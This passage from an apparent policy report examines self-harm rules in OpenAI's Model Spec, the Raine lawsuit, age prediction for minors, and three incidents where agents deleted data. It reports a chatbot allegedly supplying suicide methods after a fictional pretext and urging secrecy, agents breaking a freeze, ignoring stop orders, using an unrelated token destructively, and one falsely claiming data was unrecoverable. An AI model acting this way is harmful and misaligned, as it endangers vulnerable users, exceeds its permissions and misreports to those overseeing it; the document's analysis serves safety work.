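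## Suicide and self-harm: how the rules changed and where they failed in long conversations

OpenAI addressed suicide and self-harm earlier than emotional dependence or delusions. It had a written rule on self-harm before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and it has forbidden its models to encourage or enable self-harm since the first draft of the Model Spec. It also tested for the hazard, but apparently mostly with single prompts. Families have since alleged failures, the worst of them in conversations that went on for months.

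### The rule from 2022 to 2025

In July 2022, OpenAI wrote guidelines that seem to be for the people who produced example answers for training. Fortune (2023) reported on them the following February. The relevant page appears in the *First Amended Complaint* that the law firm Edelson PC filed for the family of a teenager who died. The page lists self-harm among several kinds of inappropriate content, including hate, violence and malware, and tells the trainers to have the model refuse requests for such content with an answer such as "I can't answer that."

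This wording covers only requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, but Edelson PC reads it as a ban on any discussion of suicide. A teenager who writes that life feels pointless has not requested such content. Trainers may have refused those messages too, but the page doesn't show whether they did.

The May 2024 draft of the Model Spec treated questions about ways to die separately from conversations about mental health. Its rule on dangerous information required the model to refuse the former. For the latter, the default was to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. OpenAI added that the model "should not change or quit the conversation". One of the draft's examples of a bad answer changes the subject, which suggests that OpenAI wanted to stop the model from abandoning people.

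In February 2025, OpenAI moved the rule to the part of the Spec on risky situations. The model still "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and the rule had platform-level authority, the highest in that edition, so no user or developer could lift it. *News Alert* (2025), a summary by the family's lawyers, wrongly describes the move as a downgrade from a prohibition to mere advice to take care. OpenAI also told the model always to advise immediate help when a user is in imminent danger. But it strengthened the mental health default too, so that the model should now "never" change or quit the conversation.

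The October 2025 edition extended the rule to delusions and mania. Under this edition, the model should also respond protectively when the context strongly suggests a risk to the user's life, even if the user never mentions suicide. In OpenAI's example, an ordinary shopping question becomes alarming because the user has just lost a job and can't pay the rent. This change filled a gap, but each worked example on suicide still consists of a single message, and the instruction never to quit the conversation remained.

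It is uncertain how much any of this text affected the model. OpenAI said in the May 2024 draft that it had not yet used the Spec in that form, though parts came from existing training documents. It launched GPT-4o five days later, so the published draft is unlikely to have shaped the model at launch, but the older documents may have contained similar instructions.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old high school student in California. He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August.

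The family's account rests on excerpts their lawyers chose from thousands of messages. They allege that Adam began telling ChatGPT about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts in late 2024, and that over the following months it gave him information about methods, sometimes along with crisis resources. In one exchange it resisted at first but answered when he gave a fictional reason for asking. He told it about several suicide attempts. When he wrote that he wanted someone in his family to discover his plans and stop him, it urged him to keep the plans hidden. Shortly before his death, it offered to help him write a farewell letter.

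The lawyers also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o to a week so it could launch before a Google event. Besides damages, the family wants age verification, parental controls and for conversations to end automatically when methods of self-harm come up (Los Angeles Times, 2025). In October 2025 the family changed its theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. This could increase the damages, but the lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew about the risks and disregarded them, according to *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025).

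OpenAI responded in court on 25 November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT. It also argued that he had got around its safety features, according to All Global News' *ChatGPT and Suicide* (2025).

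Both sides seem to agree that Adam was vulnerable before he used ChatGPT, since the family's own excerpts include a message in which he says his suicidal thoughts began at about age 11. This makes it harder to prove what caused his death, but it doesn't rule out that the chatbot contributed, because a bad answer may be most dangerous to someone who is already at risk. The figure of 100 referrals is also compatible with the allegations, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and answer a dangerous question in the next.

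The argument that he bypassed the safeguards may matter in court, but it is a weak defence of the design. A developer can anticipate that a person in crisis who wants an answer will often try another way of asking.

On 30 January 2026, a judge ordered that the Raine case be coordinated with similar ones so that one court could handle the questions they share. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the number of coordinated cases had grown to 33 by 1 December 2026. On the same day, KQED's *Families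 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible as still an open question, so the claims about Adam's conversations remain allegations.

### Whether the instructions contradicted each other

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Ostrovsky that OpenAI had given its model contradictory rules, one to keep the conversation going and another not to enable self-harm. If so, this report would class the problem as a conflicting rule.

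On paper, the platform-level rule and the user-level default on mental health are compatible. In the example from February 2025, the model satisfies both by refusing to discuss methods, giving a crisis line number and offering to keep listening. If the two conflicted, the platform-level rule would prevail.

The conflict could be more serious in training. A grader can easily see whether a reply is warm and continues the conversation, but it is harder to notice when a warm reply has accepted someone's reasons for dying. If the reward signal tracks warmth more reliably than it tracks this failure, the model may learn to be warm without learning not to accept those reasons.

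Edelson PC argues that ChatGPT's most harmful replies followed a formula from the Spec: acknowledge the feeling, reassure the user and continue the conversation. But OpenAI's examples of good replies follow the same formula. If the excerpts are accurate, the harmful replies differ because they endorsed the user's plan as well as the feeling, which broke the February edition's guidance to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior". Sycophancy explains those replies at least as well as the instruction to continue the conversation does.

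The lawyers also cite a passage that forbids the model to ask users about their intent. In the February edition, this ban is in the section on illicit behaviour and covers questions the model might ask to decide whether to refuse, so it doesn't clearly apply to a suicidal user. A model could still generalise it to conversations about suicide. That would do harm, because suicide-prevention training generally teaches people to ask directly whether someone is thinking of killing themselves.

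The word "never" is a clearer fault because it allows no exception when the conversation itself has become part of the danger, for instance when someone is still awake at four in the morning and confiding only in ChatGPT.

The lawyers' figures don't prove that the February revision increased self-harm language in Adam's chats. According to *News Alert*, the share of his chats that contained such language rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 17% in April, and the lawyers connect this rise with the revision. But his condition could have worsened in those months for other reasons, and ChatGPT was also becoming more sycophantic that spring.

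The main problem was probably that OpenAI's rule was too narrow. OpenAI had described how to respond to a single message about suicide or self-harm, but had written much less about how the response should change after the tenth or hundredth such message.

### 377 flags without a required response

OpenAI's moderation system scores the probability that a message falls into categories such as self-harm and violence. According to Edelson PC, it flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Fortune (2025) repeated the total and the lawyers' count of suicide mentions, 213 by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT.

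The comparison between the last two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reply that names a suicide helpline also mentions suicide, and ChatGPT's messages were probably much longer than Adam's. The flags are better evidence, especially the 23 with high scores and the rising weekly rate.

A flag protects users only if it leads to action, so a developer has to decide in advance what the system will do when a detector gives a certain score. After one high score, the system could switch the conversation to a more cautious model. After several high scores in a week, it could block information about suicide and self-harm methods for that account, whatever reason the user gives, and bring in a trained person. The Raines' lawyers allege that no flag ever led the system to stop one of Adam's conversations.

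They contrast this with copyright, where ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a whole book. The comparison is a little unfair to the Spec, which required a refusal in both cases, but it is fairer as a criticism of enforcement. According to the complaint, OpenAI had automatic blocks for images that did not depend on the model's judgement in the conversation.

Requiring a response also takes resources. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a trained reviewer spent 20 minutes on each person, reviewing them all would take 400,000 hours a week, or roughly 10,000 full-time staff. Automatic measures would have to come first, and people would handle the most urgent cases.

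Detectors also miss signs of self-harm, even when their reported accuracy is high. The lawyers cite an accuracy of up to 99.8% for OpenAI's system, but if one message in 1,000 concerns self-harm, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. They also allege that the system gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph Adam sent, hours before his death. A system that also considered the preceding months of conversation would have had a much better chance of recognising the danger.

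### Why long conversations are harder

On 26 August 2025, the day the family sued, OpenAI posted that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. In the passage that Edelson PC quotes, it said that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates the safeguards.

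Safeguards may fail in long conversations for several reasons. Safety training mostly uses short examples, so a conversation of several hundred messages is unlike most of what the model was trained on. The first warning also becomes a tiny part of a long text. And each new message may be only slightly more worrying than the one before, without the sudden change that would prompt a refusal in a short test.

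As with delusions, the model also builds on its own earlier replies, so one dangerous answer can become a precedent for the next.

The lawyers found two GPT-4o scores to compare in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card from August 2025. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to 100% of requests for self-harm instructions on a test with single prompts, but scored 73.5% on a newer test with several rounds of conversation. Some of the difference may come from harder questions, so the drop isn't a clean measure of the effect of length. But it does show that a perfect score on the old test, which was as narrow as the rule's examples, provided little assurance about realistic conversations.

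The family's lawyers call the explanation a distraction. They allege that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in the first exchange of a conversation, and that the real cause was OpenAI's decision to abandon categorical refusal. If they are right about the first exchanges, better performance in long conversations would have solved only part of the problem.

### A safeguard that works 99% of the time

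Even a safeguard that does not weaken will eventually fail if a user tests it often enough. Suppose that it succeeds on a share *p* of risky turns, and that each turn is independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure in *n* turns is

1 − *p*ⁿ

If *p* is 99% and *n* is 377, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99³⁷⁷, or about 98%, and the expected number of failures is nearly four. The table gives the chance of at least one failure for each of the lawyers' three counts.

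| Success rate per turn | 23 turns | 181 turns | 377 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 21% | 84% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 17% | 31% |
| 99.99% | 0.2% | 2% | 4% |

A safeguard would have to fail no more than about once in 37,500 turns to keep the chance of any failure in 377 turns below 1%. A test with a few hundred prompts can't establish a rate that low.

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not an estimate of what happened to Adam. Some of the 377 flags were probably false alarms, and a failure could be anything from a missing helpline number to lethal advice.

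The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because a model that has failed once is more likely to fail again in the same conversation. In the extreme case, the safeguard would fail on every turn for 1% of users and never for the other 99%. The average success rate would still be 99%, but a user's chance of encountering a failure would be 1% instead of 98%. That 1% would be in much greater danger, since they would get one harmful answer after another.

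Other effects raise the risk. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the question until a version works, so later attempts are not random. If safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, they may work 99% of the time at the start but only 90% of the time by the end.

A developer therefore can't tell from an average score per reply how many users will experience a serious failure. The developer has to test whole conversations, count those with at least one serious failure, and check what the model does after it.

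### Refusing or staying in the conversation

People disagree about whether a chatbot should keep talking to a suicidal person at all, but almost nobody argues that it should give that person information about methods.

On 17 September 2025, a group of clinicians published an open letter, which Edelson PC quotes. They recommended that as soon as a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT should reply that it is not human and can't provide the support the user needs. It should then direct the user to someone they trust and, in the United States, to the 988 crisis line.

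Such a rule is easy to test and hard to weaken over a long conversation, and it stops the chatbot from becoming a substitute for people who could help more. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* cites the suicide-prevention expert Shelby Rowe, who doubts that AI has the nuanced understanding to recognise psychological distress and respond to it appropriately. Because a model may miss the danger late in a long conversation, it is safer for it to refer the user to human help at the start.

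The clinicians' proposal conflicts with the Spec. The message they want is quite close to one of OpenAI's examples of a bad answer to a suicidal user, in which the model writes that it isn't a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a helpline number.

OpenAI's reasoning also has clinical support. Suicide-prevention training generally teaches people to ask about suicidal thoughts, listen without judgement, help keep the person away from anything dangerous and connect them with further support. Someone who finally writes that they want to die may take a stock reply as another rejection, and may learn to hide such thoughts from the chatbot, which would make the danger harder to detect.

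But this training is for human helpers, who can notice a change in someone's voice, stay in the room or call an ambulance. A chatbot that listens for months without involving anyone else follows only the easiest part of the advice.

A firm handover would probably save lives if most people call a friend or a helpline after the chatbot stops responding, but it could lead to more deaths if many stay alone or open another chatbot with weaker safeguards. Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide and still die doesn't show which of these is more common, because he appears to have derived it from global suicide rates and ChatGPT's share of the population, without following any users.

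A compromise seems better than either extreme. The model could refuse to discuss methods for the rest of the conversation, including in fiction, and stop all unrelated chat and role-play. It could still reply briefly and kindly, ask whether the person is safe now, and keep asking whom they can contact. This would at least remove the risk that a chatbot keeps up a pleasant conversation while someone plans suicide. The family's demand that conversations about methods end automatically is stricter, but narrower than a ban on talking about suicidal feelings.

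### Changes to the product and later tests

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) described a router that detects signs of acute distress in real time and sends those parts of a conversation to a reasoning model, even when the user has selected a different one. Detection finally has a consequence, but the router still depends on the detector, so a message or photograph that scores 0% would presumably stay with the original model. OpenAI also introduced parental controls and, later, separate principles for users under 18.

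The company published new test results the same month. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, it rated 91% of the new GPT-5 model's answers as compliant, compared with 77% for the August version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a separate set of long conversations, which it had chosen because they were likely to cause failures.

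The last result addresses the weakness that OpenAI had admitted in August, but its meaning depends on whether the 95% refers to conversations or single replies. If 95% of conversations contain no failure, that is a substantial achievement on such a difficult set. If the figure refers to single replies, a user who sends 20 risky messages would have a 64% chance of receiving at least one bad answer, assuming failures are independent.

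Conversation length still affected newer models in 2026, at least for delusions. In DelusionEval, a longer history made bad replies slightly more common. A test closer to the Raine allegations would run over several simulated weeks with ChatGPT's memory switched on. It would count a conversation as a failure if the model gave dangerous information even once, no matter how many helpline numbers it had offered before.

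## Minors: rules written without knowing the user's age

A user might ask a chatbot to play a sea captain who falls in love with her. The request is harmless from a 40-year-old who likes romantic novels, but most parents would want the chatbot to decline it from a 13-year-old. Both may type the same words, and a model that has no other information must answer them the same way. A specification that sets one level of protection for everybody must therefore either restrict the adult or fail to protect the child.

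Teenagers may need more protection. Experts told Fortune (2026) that teenagers may struggle to understand a chatbot's limitations, and that isolation and mental health problems have become more common among young people.

A developer can ask for a user's age, estimate it from behaviour or check a document. In 2025 ChatGPT mostly relied on the first method and accepted any birthday the user typed in, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. Protecting a child takes both a suitable rule and a way to know when to apply it.

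### Character.AI and the Garcia case

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, some of them romantic partners. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had used the service for months, died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into sexualised conversations and prompted him to kill himself, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*.

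Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them. Google replied that it never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and said she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. She also allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, but not over the ideas expressed in it. One alleged defect was that the app did not confirm users' ages. Under this reasoning, a court could consider whether the company should have built an age check without having to rule on any particular sentence the chatbot wrote.

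No court reached an answer in Garcia's case, because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The judge dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The terms are confidential, and a settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing. The main legal result is therefore the May 2025 ruling, which decided only whether the claims could go ahead.

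In December 2024, Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers with stricter limits. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested companion apps the following spring. Its testers easily got around the apps' age gates and Character.AI's protections for teenagers, according to *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’*.

In October 2025 the company went further and announced it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November. With the ban, the company doesn't have to write a teenage version of every rule, but the age check matters even more, because a 14-year-old who passes for 18 gets the adult product.

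### Meta's written permission

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It defined which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's products, so it served as a behavioural specification. The standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. In one example, the user mentions still being in high school, and a romantic reply is listed as acceptable. The standards did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

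Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and conceded that enforcement had been uneven. Two weeks later Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with them. It also limited teenagers' access to some of its characters.

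This is the clearest case of a conflicting rule among the incidents, because the written standard itself permitted the harm. The user in the example gives away her age, so uncertainty about age cannot explain it. The standard did distinguish children by age, but its cutoff at 13 was in the wrong place.

More testing would not have helped either, because a tester who checked the model against these standards would have marked the romantic reply as correct. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, so another internal review might also have let the passage through. Publishing the standards would probably have worked better. OpenAI's Model Spec has its own faults, but it is public, and readers' objections would almost certainly have forced the company to quickly remove a paragraph allowing romance with children.

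### The Under-18 Principles

OpenAI added a section for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec on 18 December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put teenagers' safety first, encourage them to seek support from people offline, treat them neither as children nor as adults, and be open about what the model can do. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

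The table compares the new section with the rules for everyone, using a copy of the text on CSDN, a Chinese site for software developers.

| Subject | Rule for all users | Addition or clarification for under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | No encouragement or instructions | The ban holds in fiction, hypotheticals, history and education |
| Romance | No role-play that could undermine real-world ties | No immersive romantic role-play at all |
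| Sex and violence | Limits on explicit detail | No first-person role-play, even if it is not graphic |
| Dangerous activities | No practical instructions for harmful or illegal acts | Also covers risky stunts and challenges that are legal for adults |
| Body image | No encouragement of unhealthy eating | No criticism of appearance and no restrictive diets, such as intermittent fasting |
| Secrets | A balance between autonomy and safety | No help with hiding symptoms or dangerous supplies from trusted caregivers |

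The first and last rows bear directly on the Raine family's allegations that ChatGPT accepted a fictional excuse and urged their son to keep his plans hidden. Applying the last row could also cause harm if the caregiver is the danger. The word "trusted" allows the model to suggest a different adult to a teenager with a violent father, as long as it recognises the situation.

These principles have root-level authority, so neither a teenager nor an outside developer can override them. ChatGPT's software, not the model, determines whom they cover, by adding a note to the conversation that instructs the model to follow them. If the software misclassifies a 15-year-old as an adult, the principles don't take effect.

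OpenAI tightened the section in August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings, prompts and filters that ChatGPT switches on for younger users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that the model should avoid romantic language and should not foster emotional dependence or suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. OpenAI's head of youth, Lauren Jonas, added that it "shouldn't call itself a friend", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*.

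The rule is narrower than that description. In the passage quoted in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the model should take extra care not to "initiate" such language, but this doesn't cover how it should answer a teenager who already calls it a best friend. The rule on real-world ties leaves much the same gap.

### How age prediction works

OpenAI began rolling out an age prediction model in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the model bases its predictions on the topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active, how they use the account and the account's age. If it predicts that the user may be under 18, the account moves to the teenage version, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. An adult can reverse the change by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

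Such a system can take a teenager for an adult or an adult for a teenager. OpenAI can reduce the first error by moving accounts on weaker evidence, but this increases the second. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a user is a minor, *t* is the harm of giving a minor the adult version and *a* is the harm of giving an adult the teenage one. The teenage version is the better choice when *pt* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*, which means when

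*p* > *a* / (*a* + *t*)

If treating a minor as an adult is nine times as bad as treating an adult as a minor, OpenAI should give the teenage version of ChatGPT to anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a minor. Roughly one user in ten may be a minor, so a user about whom OpenAI knows nothing is already close to that threshold. In December 2025, OpenAI similarly promised to default to the under-18 experience when it was not confident about someone's age.

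OpenAI had not published the accuracy of its age-prediction system when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. The best available figure, from the Wall Street Journal via The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, is that the system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The same report put the number of under-18 users at about 100 million a week, so up to 12 million teenagers could be misclassified. The true number is probably lower, since some teenagers state their real age and don't depend on the prediction.

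Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the system mistakes adults for minors, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version. Even a low error rate would affect many people, because most users are adults. The table is based on the assumption that ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and 100 million users who are minors, and that the system identifies 88% of the minors.

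| Adults wrongly classified | Number of adults affected | Adults' share of accounts in the teenage version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 9% |
| 5% | 45 million | 34% |
| 10% | 90 million | 51% |

Each of these adults has to accept the restrictions or prove their age. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. But someone who objects to OpenAI analysing their conversations to guess their age can stop it only by verifying their age, if their account offers that option. OpenAI has called identity checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

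The harm from each error also depends on what the adult version allows. OpenAI had planned an "adult mode" with erotic text for early 2026, and its advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed it. In March the company postponed the launch indefinitely, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems. If the adult version included erotica, missing a teenager would do more harm, so the right threshold would be lower still.

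In September 2026 Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's age prediction. It registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and had testers write like young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations, summer camp and middle-school homework. ChatGPT didn't move any of the accounts to its teenage version, even after testers wrote that they were 13. In some replies it stated that the user was 13.

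If the system finds 88% of minors, it would miss three typical teenagers in a row about 0.2% of the time. These accounts were not typical, because they were only days old and the system uses account age as a signal. The test still shows that the account system did not act on information about age that was available to the model in the conversation. A direct statement of age is better evidence than the time of day, and acting on it would reduce adults' privacy very little.

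### Tests with simulated teenagers

Most independent tests have used accounts identified as belonging to teenagers, so they measure the rules and training more than the age check. In August 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and judged more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses to be dangerous. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour but then produced detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*). That November, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still missed warning signs of conditions such as eating disorders, mania and psychosis.

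The 2026 assessment is more informative because its testers ran the same prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, more than 4,000 in all. Child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named type of professional or a medical service. The table shows the results for those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

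| The reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The three-point fall in the third row could easily be chance with 201 prompts. The other changes are larger and go in different directions. The Under-18 Principles call for the rise in the last row, and the reviewers found much of the advice clinically sound. But the share of depression prompts whose replies named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, and the share for suicide and self-harm prompts fell from 88% to 77%.

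ChatGPT also almost stopped asking questions. Before the launch, nearly every reply to these prompts contained one, often to check whether the user was in immediate danger, but only 13% did afterwards. Asking "Are you safe right now?" is a basic part of helping someone in crisis. OpenAI may have wanted to make the chatbot less engaging, which would be reasonable with a lonely teenager, but ChatGPT still often ended its replies with an offer to keep talking.

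The new limits on friendship had little visible effect. Common Sense Media put 168 prompts on everyday teenage subjects to accounts aged 13 and 17, and most replies were functionally the same before and after the launch. When a user wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably refused romantic and sexual role-play but was less consistent in refusing violence. In one case it said it would keep a shooting scene non-graphic, then narrated the scene in the first person, which the rule forbids even without gore.

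OpenAI's own tests may explain some of this. The company added under-18 evaluations to its system cards, and its announcement lists self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. It does not mention friendship or emotional dependence, although the launch made the rules on both stricter.

Parental alerts are OpenAI's main way of bringing in a human. They work only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. OpenAI employees review what the system flags and aim to alert the parent within an hour. Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new linked accounts and had testers write explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour, but no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts start working about three hours after the accounts are linked. This explains only some of the failures, because some of the accounts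 had been linked for longer.

The study has other weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teenage version may not have caused the differences. Common Sense Media did not measure how often its raters agreed. Its testing institute takes money from makers of some of the products it rates, and Common Sense Media formed an alliance with OpenAI in January 2026 on protections for young people, though these ties would more likely soften its verdict. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off the service until it is safe.

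OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues for giving teenagers access with protections. It compares a ban to telling an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18, and reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information or practical work in a given week. A ban would also depend on the same age check, and teenagers who lied about their age would lose the partial protections they have now.

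### Laws and the rules that followed

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The orders did not set rules for the chatbots' behaviour.

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, including referral to crisis services. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial, repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual acts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

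Two of these duties closely match the Under-18 Principles, which ban sexual role-play and require the model to remind teenagers that it is not human. The crisis duty matches a rule OpenAI already had. Break reminders became a product feature instead of a rule for the model. Common Sense Media's testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in very long single chats. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats.

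The timing suggests legal pressure but doesn't prove it. OpenAI published the principles two weeks before SB 243 took effect, and about a week after 42 state attorneys general asked technology companies for stronger protections, as CDO Magazine noted. But OpenAI had already shown a draft to outside experts, so it must have started work before that request.

Common Sense Media describes a new California law that will require companies to switch off certain advertising and data settings for teenagers. The group also warns that a December 2025 White House executive order would block state laws on children and AI, although the order exempts child safety from the federal override it proposes. Companies do not have to file their first annual reports under SB 243 until July 2027, so as of December 2026 there is little official evidence of whether that law works.

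SB 243's duties to minors apply only when the company knows the user's age, so a company that never asks could owe children less than one that tries to find out. It is also unclear whether predicting a user's age counts as knowing it, or whether a company "knows" that a user is 13 when its chatbot has just written that in a reply.

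## Agents: rules for actions that are hard to undo

In the chatbot incidents, the harm depended on a person believing a reply or acting on it. That person could, at least in principle, reconsider or get a better answer. When an agent deletes a database, the harm happens as soon as the command runs, and apologizing afterward doesn't restore the data.

An agent takes many steps between one human message and the next. If it makes a wrong assumption in the third step, it may build on it for another twenty before anyone looks. Specifications deal with this mainly through rules on side effects. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec uses the term broadly to cover money spent, emails sent, files deleted, permissions widened and even the user's time.

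### Three deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing without his permission, but it could still write to the live production database. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent ran a command that erased data on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

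When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had broken the freeze and had panicked. It also wrote that he could not roll the database back, but he tried and the rollback worked. This false statement could have done more damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. The claim of panic explains little, since a model generates an account of its past actions the same way it generates any other text. Replit's chief executive wrote that the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically.

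In the second case, from February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and to wait for her approval before acting. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the program had to summarize the earlier conversation to make room. Yue thinks the summary left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails in bulk and continued after she told it from her phone to stop, so she ran to her computer and ended the program. Afterwards the agent wrote that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. That is hard to reconcile with her explanation, and is another reason not to rely on such confessions. Mail services usually keep deleted messages for some weeks, so she could probably recover most of them.

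PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, had a worse experience that April. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent hit a credentials problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored its backups in the same place, so a single command deleted both within seconds.

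The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. At first, Crane could restore only a backup about three months old. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately.

All three stories come mainly from the person affected, although Replit and Railway both confirmed that the deletions happened.

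### Failures of the model and excessive permissions

Each of these incidents needed two faults: a model that took a bad step, and a system that let the step go through.

| Incident | What the model did wrong | What the system allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Changed data during a freeze and misreported the chance of recovery | Write access to live data during development |
| Inbox, February 2026 | Deleted emails without the approval it was meant to wait for | Bulk deletion, with no reliable way to stop it from a phone |
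| PocketOS, April 2026 | Used a token it had no reason to use and guessed what the command would affect | A token that worked for every operation, and backups on the same volume |

Better training makes the first kind of fault rarer, and tighter permissions limit the damage when it happens anyway. Suppose a popular agent runs a million risky commands a day across all its users, and the model misjudges only one in 100,000. That still means ten bad commands a day. If the agent's account can't delete live data, none of the ten can destroy a live database.

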